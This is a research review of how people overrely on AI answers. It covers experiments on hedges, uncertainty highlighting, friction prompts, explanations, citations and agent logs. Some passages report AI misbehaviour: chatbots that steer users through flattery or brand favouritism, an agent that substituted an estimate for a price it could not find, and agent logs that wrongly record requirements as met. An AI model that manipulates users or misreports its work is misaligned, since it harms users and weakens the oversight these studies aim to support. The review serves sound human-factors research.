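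Overall, 63.9% of final answers were right in the group that never saw hedges, compared with 72.8% in the first-person group, a significant improvement. The impersonal group's 67.9% was not significantly better than the result without hedges. An exploratory analysis separated questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table restates the results of that analysis as errors caught and right answers rejected, and gives the d′ calculated from each pair.

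| Group and type of answer | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, plain answers | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.91 |

Within the first-person group, hedging barely changed d′. People caught more errors in hedged answers and rejected slightly more right ones, as they would if they had only become more suspicious. The impersonal hedge increased both by more, and d′ fell. These results are what one would expect from hedges that carry no information about which answers are wrong.

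The first-person group as a whole caught more errors than the group that never saw hedges, even in answers without hedges, and did not reject more right answers. Seeing occasional hedges may lead people to check more of an assistant's answers. The first-person group reported searching the internet for 34.1% of answers with a hedge and 23.0% of answers without one. But the difference in searching between the groups was not significant, and the comparison of errors across groups is rough because the estimates come from separate statistical models.

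People still overrelied on the AI a lot when it hedged. On questions the AI got wrong, people without AI answered 64.7% correctly, compared with 52.0% for people who saw its wrong answer with a first-person hedge.

Testing an assistant that is wrong half the time also makes suspicion look more useful than it would usually be. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and its maker adds a first-person hedge to all of them. If the differences within the first-person group carried over, users would catch about four more errors and reject about 28 more right answers. With the impersonal hedge, they would catch about eight more errors and reject about 111 more right answers. Hedging every answer is therefore a bad idea, unless missing an error is far worse than making a needless check. Hedging only the answers likely to be wrong could work much better.

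How much people rely on an answer depends on the exact phrase used to introduce it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested dozens of openings in a trivia task where people could use the model's answer or look the question up themselves. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular certainty. A designer who uses "I'm pretty sure" to signal confidence may therefore be making users less likely to rely on the answer.

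People also interpret hedges differently. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 102 of the 186 people who saw hedges thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to appear human, which would give them little reason to check the answer. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, so companies have a commercial reason to avoid them.

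### Highlighted passages

Highlighting can show which part of an answer is doubtful. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Bo and colleagues coloured a token red if its probability was below about 37%, and pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. They told participants that the colours meant "uncertain" and "slightly uncertain", but not how they had calculated this.

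However, these probabilities measure how likely the model was to choose particular words, and they can be low even when the facts are right. If an assistant could equally well have written "must give notice" or "has to give notice", the phrase may turn red although both versions are correct. Meanwhile, "1 December" stays uncoloured if the model gave it a high probability, even when the deadline is 1 November. Bo and colleagues mention that research on programming assistants has instead highlighted the words a person is most likely to need to edit, which is closer to what a user wants to know.

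In at least one earlier experiment, highlighting reduced overreliance when people used an AI system to search for information. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, however, it mostly made people hesitate. On the LSAT questions, they resisted more wrong advice but rejected nearly half of the right advice. On the jar questions, they adopted good advice almost completely 30% of the time, compared with 47% for plain advice (p = 0.02). They also spent longer on the advice and rated it less accurate and less helpful.

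After the LSAT advice, people who saw highlighting also gained more confidence when they had made the wrong decision about whether to follow it than when they had made the right one. Among people who saw the disclaimer, those who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than those who followed right advice.

A more recent experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), found the opposite effect on acceptance. Marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more often overall, with no sign that they detected errors better. Unmarked text may look as if someone has verified it, though the experiment doesn't establish this. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

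The researchers also tried marking uncertainty at an intermediate level, for the relations stated in an answer. People who saw these marks clicked fewer links, searched the web less, and reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information, though they did not agree with the AI more often. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* warns that such displays may replace independent checking. If the café owner's answer marks a fee as uncertain but not "1 December", she may look up the fee and never open the renewal clause.

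## Does added friction help people catch errors?

Friction can make people accept fewer wrong answers from an AI system, but there is little evidence that it improves their decisions overall. Friction is a step that users must complete before accepting an answer, such as typing something before the screen will continue. Users can't ignore this step as they can a warning. Most of these designs are forms of cognitive forcing, meant to make users think as well as slow them down.

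An assistant could require a user to enter her own answer, such as a deadline, before it shows its answer. If she entered 1 November and the assistant answered 1 December, she would notice the difference and might ask why. A forced wait gives her time to form a guess but doesn't require one. A third design hides the answer until she requests it, because people sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for and may read more closely when they did ask.

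Suppose a user asks an assistant for the last day she can cancel a contract before it renews. A partial answer might show her the renewal clause and the notice period but leave her to count the days. Another design makes her click a button before she sees the assistant's answer, perhaps with a reminder that she knows the subject better than the assistant does. Some newer designs show her questions about the assistant's assumptions, such as what start date it used for the contract.

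These designs rest on a theory that people make most decisions with quick rules of thumb and save slow, analytical thinking for a few. On this view, users form a general impression of how good the AI is and rely on that instead of weighing each answer separately. Doctors already use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt such habits. Clinical studies suggest that these interruptions improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias does, so a law that requires only awareness may leave out the more effective measure.

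### The founding experiment

Much of the later research builds on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of cases it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient, a mistake people could spot in the photograph.

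Some participants worked without AI. Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one of them added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Three friction designs withheld the same suggestion and explanation, one until the participant asked for them, one until the participant had answered, and one for 30 seconds. Participants answered 12 scored questions with each design they used, and the AI was wrong on three of them.

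| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Friction designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: person chose the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: whole answer right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: person found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: whole answer right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Friction reduced overreliance on the wrong ingredient by 16 percentage points. But even with friction, people who saw a wrong suggestion did much worse than people who had no AI. Overreliance on the AI's whole answer, including the replacement, fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. The three friction designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a designer can't use this experiment to choose among them.

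Overall accuracy hardly changed, probably because a loss when the AI was right nearly cancelled out the gain when it was wrong. Friction raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong. On the rest, the averages in the table imply that people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with friction, compared with about 72% with the ordinary designs. These are rough figures calculated from rounded averages, and Buçinca and colleagues did not report a test of the five-point loss.

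The same figures give some evidence of better discernment. People rejected the AI's ingredient 52% of the time when it was wrong, up from 36%, and about 33% of the time when it was right, up from 28%. That raises d′ from about 0.2 to 0.5, which is still low.

Participants rated the friction designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though neither difference was significant. But when the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design from satisfaction ratings could easily pick one that leads users to miss more errors.

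The researchers also measured need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. With friction, overreliance on the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% in the higher-scoring half. It fell from 50% to 37% in the lower-scoring half, but that drop was not significant. On questions the AI got wrong, friction significantly improved whole answers only in the higher-scoring half, from 2% to 11%.

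Buçinca and colleagues worry that friction could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and those who don't. That is possible, but they tested each group separately and did not report a test of whether the benefits differed. Both groups got significantly better at finding the right ingredient, by similar amounts (21 and 17 points). The people who enjoyed thinking liked friction less than the ordinary designs, while the others rated the two about equally.

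### Results on other tasks

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested friction on work closer to what people now do with AI assistants. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried through to the draft.

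Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then clicked "Proceed". A second group picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. A third named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed, and a fourth answered both prompts. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the error.

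The assumptions group missed the fewest errors and the what-if group missed the most, a significant difference (p = 0.008). But no group differed significantly from the one that only clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group also rejected the fewest good drafts and the "Proceed" group the most, but none of those differences was significant. The paper concludes that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance". Its comparisons show only that people missed fewer errors with this prompt than with the what-if prompt, which doesn't help a company decide whether to add a prompt at all.

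A statistical model in the appendix contradicts even that result. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it estimates accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the "Proceed" group and 58% for the what-if group, which reverses the main finding. The finding about tasks is also reversed, and people seem to judge work with errors more accurately than work without them. If the model had counted wrong judgements as right ones, that would explain both reversals. However, Ghosh and colleagues describe the model's results as consistent with the main ones, so the experiment is weak evidence until someone resolves the conflict.

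The "Proceed" group also faced a lot of friction. Its members rated each draft twice and wrote feedback on it, with a possible bonus for good feedback. The experiment may therefore understate how much a prompt would help someone who normally skims a draft and sends it.

Friction also failed in an experiment on decisions about the risk of violence in a psychiatric setting (Vejandla and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026, cited in Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, *AI Watchdog*, 2026). Among 373 participants, three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that came from the AI's recommendations, particularly for those low in need for cognition.

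One possible reason is that extra thinking helps most when people can find the answer in the material they are given. A photograph of a meal contains the answer, but a patient's file may not show whether that patient will become violent. In the income-prediction experiment by Zhang's team, people similarly knew when to doubt the AI but had no better answer of their own.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran an experiment on chatbots that steer their users, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. They assigned 150 people to five groups and had them plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot. In two groups, a separate program gave a warning whenever it detected steering, and one of these groups also had to write a reply to the warning.

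People who saw no warnings followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning alone significantly reduced this to 53.7%. The rate for a warning plus the written reply was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. With 30 people per group, the experiment was too small to determine whether the reply weakened the warning or made no difference. It also tested whether people resisted steering, not whether they caught factual errors, and it's unclear from these results whether they rejected good advice too.

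Partial explanations have had better results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Every participant saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. On these tasks, the information in the explanation seems to have helped more than having to fill in the gaps. People high in need for cognition again benefited more.

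*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins et al., 2024) studied selective friction, which appears only on some topics. Participants answered questions on several subjects and could click to see a language model's answer. On selected topics, they first had to click past a button that reminded them how their own expertise compared with the model's. People chose to see the model's answer less often on those topics, and their accuracy barely changed.

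Collins and colleagues describe this as modulating overreliance, but clicking measures use of the model, not overreliance on it. The result is still useful because it suggests that people lost little by consulting the model less. Behaviour also changed on topics with no added friction, so designers can't assume that friction will affect only the topics they add it to.

### Suspicion, clicking through and leaving

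Friction may only make people reject more answers, and the LSAT experiment by Bo's team doesn't rule this out. People who saw implicit answers rejected more advice, both wrong and right, than people who saw plain advice. The rejection rates imply that d′ rose from about 0.26 to 0.53, much like the rise in the meal experiment. But these rates come from two questions, and the improvement in how selectively people followed advice was not significant.

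By contrast, in the rearrest predictions that Guo's team reanalysed, answering before seeing the AI's advice made people slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. So friction improves discernment only in some cases.

Users may also learn to get past a prompt without thinking. The café owner, for example, can type any date to make the assistant's answer appear. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which cognitive forcing worsened automation bias and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors.

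Ghosh's participants engaged with the prompts. They had to examine the assumptions behind only one step of each plan, but on average they examined several. However, they were paid and knew that good feedback could earn a bonus. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for mostly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. That is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it also removes people who resemble the users most likely to click through.

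A designer can make it harder for users to click through without checking by asking for something they can only get from the source. If the assistant asks a café owner to copy the notice period from her contract, she has to open the contract. A 30-second wait doesn't require her to check anything, and she can spend it looking at her phone. Even a good prompt may lose its effect once she has seen it many times.

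Some users will stop using an AI assistant that adds friction. In the meal experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient 42% of the time, compared with 57% for people using the friction designs, so anyone who quit the AI because of the friction would have lost a useful tool. Researchers can also mistake quitting for success. *AI Watchdog* counted unanswered decisions, which made up 18% of the decisions at the end of its two tasks, as resistance to the chatbot.

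The effect of friction also depends on which action it slows down. In the annotation experiment, people corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra effort. If a user can accept a date with one click but has to use a three-field form to change it, the friction is in the wrong place. The designer should make answers easy to check and correct, and add any extra step before acceptance.

### When friction pays

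Even well-placed friction delays people on every answer, including the right ones. It is worth adding when the errors it prevents cost more than the time it takes and the right answers it leads people to reject. Per answer, the condition is:

e × Δd × C > T + (1 − e) × Δf × R

Here e is the share of answers that are wrong, Δd is the extra share of those errors that people catch and correct, and C is the cost of a missed error. T is the cost of the extra time, Δf is the extra share of right answers that people reject, and R is the cost of each such rejection.

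Suppose friction takes the café owner 30 seconds and her time is worth €30 an hour, so T is €0.25. Suppose it also raises her error detection rate by 15 percentage points and her false alarm rate by five, roughly the changes the meal experiment suggests. If the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, whether the friction is worthwhile depends on what an error costs and what she does after rejecting an answer.

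| Question and response to a rejected answer | Cost of a missed error | Cost of a false rejection | Gain per answer | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice deadline; she spends ten minutes rechecking | €5,000 | €5 | €15.00 | €0.50 |
| A shop's opening hours; she spends ten minutes rechecking | €20 | €5 | €0.06 | €0.50 |
| Notice deadline; she uses her own wrong date instead | €5,000 | €5,000 | €15.00 | €245.25 |

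Friction is clearly worthwhile in the first case but wastes time in the second. Under these assumptions, a ten-minute recheck is worthwhile whenever a missed error costs more than about €165. If a new model is wrong only 0.2% of the time, that threshold rises to about €1,665, so friction that was worth adding to an old model may not be worth keeping when the model is replaced.

The third case is the dangerous one. If rejecting a right answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, and 98% of answers are right, friction has to raise the detection rate by at least 49 times as much as it raises the false alarm rate, which few designs could do. In the meal experiment, friction raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by five points when the AI was right. With those effects, friction would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the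 time. The experiment's simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, just above that level. A design for an assistant that is usually right therefore has to get users who doubt an answer to check the contract rather than rely on their memory.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forms of friction only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially, and predicting those cases from the AI's uncertainty and how much the user enjoys effortful thinking. The assistant that marks 900 answers "95% sure", 45 of them wrong, and 100 answers "60% sure", 40 of them wrong, illustrates the use of uncertainty. If friction helps people catch an extra 15% of errors in both groups, interrupting them on the 100 doubtful answers catches six more errors, or one for every 17 interruptions, while interrupting them on the other 900 catches about seven more,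 or one for every 133.

Friction would be worth adding to the doubtful answers if a missed error cost more than about €7, compared with €65 for the rest. These figures depend on confidence scores that track the assistant's errors, and on friction working equally well in both groups, which nobody has shown. They also assume that people treat the uninterrupted answers as they did before, which is doubtful because Collins and colleagues saw behaviour change on topics without friction. If the café owner's assistant interrupts her only on contracts with handwritten amendments, she may take the lack of an interruption on a standard contract as a sign that the date is correct.

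## Do explanations, sources and activity logs help people catch errors?

Explanations, sources and activity logs can help people catch errors by making an AI system's answer easier to check, but often they only make it more convincing. Unlike friction, which only makes a user pause, an explanation gives her something to check. Suppose the café owner's assistant answers, "1 December, because the contract renews on 1 January and requires one month's notice." If the contract actually requires two months' notice, she could compare the explanation with the contract and discover that the date is wrong. But she could also find the explanation sensible and put 1 December in her calendar without checking the contract.

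### When explanations only persuade

When an AI is more accurate than the people using it, explanations can raise their scores just by making them agree with it more, even if the explanations don't help them tell which answers are wrong. Early experiments found that people who saw explanations did better than people working alone, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in almost every case the AI alone did better still. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone got 87.0%, so people would have scored higher by agreeing with it every time.

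Bansal and colleagues removed this shortcut by using AI systems about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer LSAT questions. About 100 completed each version. One group saw the AI's answers with confidence scores, and other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer, and for the LSAT they were short written arguments.

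On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their results. Accuracy on the beer reviews was 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence scores and 88% when they also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations that used phrases chosen by a researcher worked no better than those that used phrases chosen by software.

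When the AI was unsure, the researchers also showed some participants the case for its second choice as well as its first. These participants agreed with the AI's uncertain answers less often, but their final accuracy didn't improve, which fits Guo's reanalysis of the LSAT results.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

Perhaps those explanations failed because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. People weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer or doing the task themselves against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing.

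Suppose the café owner values her time at €30 an hour, the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, and a wrong date in a small contract would cost her €200. Accepting the date unchecked then has an expected cost of €4. Suppose also that any check would catch a wrong date.

| Contract and explanation | Accept unchecked | Read the whole contract | Check the explanation | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
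| One page, with the clause quoted | €4.00 | €1.00 (2 minutes) | €0.50 (1 minute) | Check the explanation |
| 40 pages, with a paragraph of reasoning | €4.00 | €10.00 (20 minutes) | €10.50 (21 minutes) | Accept |
| 40 pages, with the page and clause number | €4.00 | €10.00 (20 minutes) | €1.50 (3 minutes) | Check the explanation |

With the one-page contract, she would check the date even without an explanation, so the quoted clause prevents no extra errors. With the long contract, the paragraph of reasoning doesn't help, because she would have to read the contract to verify it. The page number does help, because it makes the date easy enough to find that she checks it. In general, an explanation prevents overreliance only if the expected loss from accepting the answer justifies the effort of checking with the explanation but not without it. As with friction, this depends on the stakes and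 the error rate.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory with 731 people in five maze experiments, using some groups in more than one comparison. Participants picked the real exit from four options, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

The drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance on small or medium mazes. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy. Greater suspicion alone would probably have lowered accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Written directions ("left, up, right...") worked no better than no explanation, presumably because they are tedious to follow.

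In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. People also overrelied less when the bonus for each correct maze rose from $0.01 to $0.50. In the last experiment, people gave up more pay to get a drawn route than to get written directions, as one would expect if they valued the effort it saved.

These results show that explanations can help people catch errors under favourable conditions. The conditions were favourable because the researchers designed every wrong explanation to contain a visible mistake. A language model, however, can give a wrong date with a reason that looks as good as the reason for a right one.

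### What lets a person verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions can be very hard to find but are quick to check. A highlighted sentence stating that Einstein was born in Ulm lets a reader check an answer about his birthplace, if the text comes from a trusted source. Highlighting the cheerful phrases in a film review doesn't show whether the review is positive, because the writer may go on to call the film terrible.

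Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In 24, it did not. In 21 of those, people with AI did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three they did better, but they also did so when shown only the AI's recommendation and confidence. In all five results where the explanation allowed verification, people with AI did better than either alone. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand.

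Their argument implies that designers should judge an explanation by whether it helps the user check the answer. Much research has tried to make explanations faithful, meaning that they accurately describe how the AI reached its answer. Faithful explanations help engineers find faults in a system, but the café owner doesn't need to know how the assistant arrived at 1 December, and a list of thousands of numerical weights would be useless to her. She needs the renewal clause, which would let her check the date even if the assistant had guessed it.

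A check can also answer one question but leave a related one open. If a proposed route through a maze goes through a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. If the assistant lists five deadlines and quotes a clause for each, the café owner can check those five, but she can't tell from the quotations whether it left out a sixth. The quotations therefore help with errors of commission much more than with errors of omission.

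Some answers can't be verified when the decision is made. No explanation can establish whether a defendant will be arrested again, because that depends on future events. The assistant can also give a right answer with a bad explanation. If it gives the correct date but cites the wrong clause, the café owner might reject the date, and at best she has to work it out herself.

### Explanations and sources from language models

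Language models usually give reasons to support their answers without being asked, but these reasons may not describe how the model produced the answer. Some of the researchers who tested hedged wording went on to test such reasons, along with links to sources, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. They could open its sources but were asked not to search the web themselves.

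Each answer was shown on its own, with an explanation, with three sources, or with both. The table restates the results as errors caught and right answers rejected, and gives the d′ calculated from each pair of figures.

| What came with the answer | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
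| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. This made errors hard to catch, and the low detection rates don't show how people would do on questions they know something about.

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone worked better, because people caught more errors and rejected fewer right answers. They still accepted 68.2% of wrong answers.

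Many assistants show both explanations and sources. Whether this works better than showing sources alone depends on how accurate the assistant is. People caught the most errors with sources alone, but they accepted more right answers when they also had an explanation. If these rates held for other assistants, showing both would produce more correct final answers whenever the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people would get about 74% of answers right with both and 69% with sources alone. A company that cared mostly about catching errors might still choose sources alone.

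In this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and people opened at least one for only 25.8% of the answers that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Those who didn't open one answered correctly 24.2% of the time, but opening sources may not explain the difference, because people who chose to open them may have been more careful anyway.

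Observation changes how often people open sources. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to a researcher on a video call, and they opened sources 63.8% of the time. A company that tested its source links this way could greatly overestimate how often customers would use them.

Some explanations revealed the error by contradicting themselves. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, making Brazil's share about half. Participants caught 30.3% of wrong answers with an inconsistent explanation and 16.7% of those with a consistent one. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions to questions at random, so those three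 questions may have been easier.

Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. That seems worth testing, since nearly 70% of people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. But it wouldn't help people catch errors with consistent explanations, which may make up a growing share of errors as models improve.

### When a citation does not support the claim

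A citation can mislead people who treat its presence as proof. The café owner's assistant might write "1 December (clause 14)" when clause 14 is about deliveries. She will learn that something is wrong if she reads the clause, but otherwise the citation may make the wrong date look as if someone has checked it.

Two experiments found that even bad citations can raise trust. In the preregistered experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults AI-generated answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was the same even when the links were broken, irrelevant or invented.

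In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and got answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Participants inspected the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though hovering the mouse over a link counted as inspecting it. People who inspected an answer's random citations rated their trust in it at 7.55 out of 10 on average, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing that a citation was irrelevant therefore seems to have removed the trust it would have added, without making people distrust the answer.

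Neither experiment measured whether people accepted more wrong answers, so they don't show that bad citations increase overreliance. They do suggest that source links are a limited safeguard. Suppose an assistant gives 100 wrong answers, each with a link to a page that contradicts it. If people inspected links as rarely as they did in the chatbot experiment, they would see at most ten contradictions. Displaying the relevant passage beside the answer could help more than adding links, because users wouldn't have to open anything. The clause panel that the assistant's maker planned to test would do this if it showed the right clause.

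### Checking an agent's work from its log

AI agents are harder to check than chatbots because they carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching websites, comparing prices and filling in forms. Most provide a log of their actions, often with summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in such logs. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

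In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could watch or correct it as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. The log recorded what the agent had done, but participants found it long and repetitive.

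The second study compared three kinds of summary for finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent might have assumed that the family doesn't live in the state and so can't get a resident's discount.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong results | Correct judgements of right results | Average time per task |
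|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with linked screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the result is right, because an agent can visit the right website and still read the wrong price. People did worst with the flowchart, perhaps because it gave the most prominence to the plan. However, each summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong results, so the specification's tasks may have been easier.

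For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the specification with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it led to the relevant screenshot and text. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the results were wrong.

When people correctly identified a wrong result, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 seconds with the log. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the log, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Based on the paper's averages, participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right results. Participants wrongly rejected two of these with the log and none with the new interface.

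Participants were still more confident when they accepted a wrong result with the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the log. This is a problem for oversight because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask a colleague or look again. The study had only 12 participants, so all of these estimates are uncertain. The range of plausible values for the time saved includes zero, and the range for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

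The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface displayed a green tick. A tick is quicker to read than a log, but it doesn't verify anything if it repeats the agent's mistake. Participants could also use a web browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. This could have hidden benefits or prevented harms that the new interface would have for people who check less.

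### The condition that fits best

Explanations seem to help when a wrong answer's explanation looks different from a right answer's, and when noticing the difference takes less effort than working out the answer. For example, if an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the user can see the error without solving the maze. Highlighted words in a beer review don't meet the first condition, because the AI can highlight persuasive words for either answer. A green tick is easy to read, but it doesn't help if it also appears beside requirements the agent failed to meet. A company can test for both conditions before running a trial by showing people explanations for right and wrong answers and measuring how accurately and quickly they tell the two apart.

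Some results don't fit this explanation. The drawn routes should have saved effort on the medium mazes too, but they didn't clearly reduce overreliance there. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, highlighting the words behind the AI's answers about book reviews raised accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was wrong, although the highlights don't show whether an answer is correct. The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious to most people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

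Most people accepted answers like the Brazil one, even though its explanation contained the evidence against it and checking took one simple comparison. Making an answer easy to check doesn't help people who aren't looking for a mistake. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which presenting an AI system's assessment as a question improved people's discernment more than a causal explanation did. A question gives people no evidence to check, so it probably helped by prompting them to examine what they already had.

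## Do the gains last in real work?

There is very little evidence on whether gains from warnings, friction or sources last in real work. Most trials so far lasted a single session and used volunteers who had no special knowledge of the task and saw far more errors than ordinary users would. At work, users may be experts or in a hurry, and may already have accepted hundreds of correct answers. They may also be checking an AI agent's finished work instead of a single answer. The studies closest to these conditions suggest that expertise only partly protects people from overreliance, and that people can check an agent's work, miss an error and still feel confident.

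### When an agent does the whole task

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. The interviewees said they checked less when they were rushed, when the stakes were low or after a run of good results. Some didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

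The researchers then had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Six participants rated themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced, so they were not a group of professional programmers. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the other two, it had a visible failure, meaning that it failed the checks and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants had to get a pass before moving on, but the researchers told them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

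One task was to add up gym members' charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high after failures as after successes (4.12 and 4.30 in the first half of the session), so it was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect.

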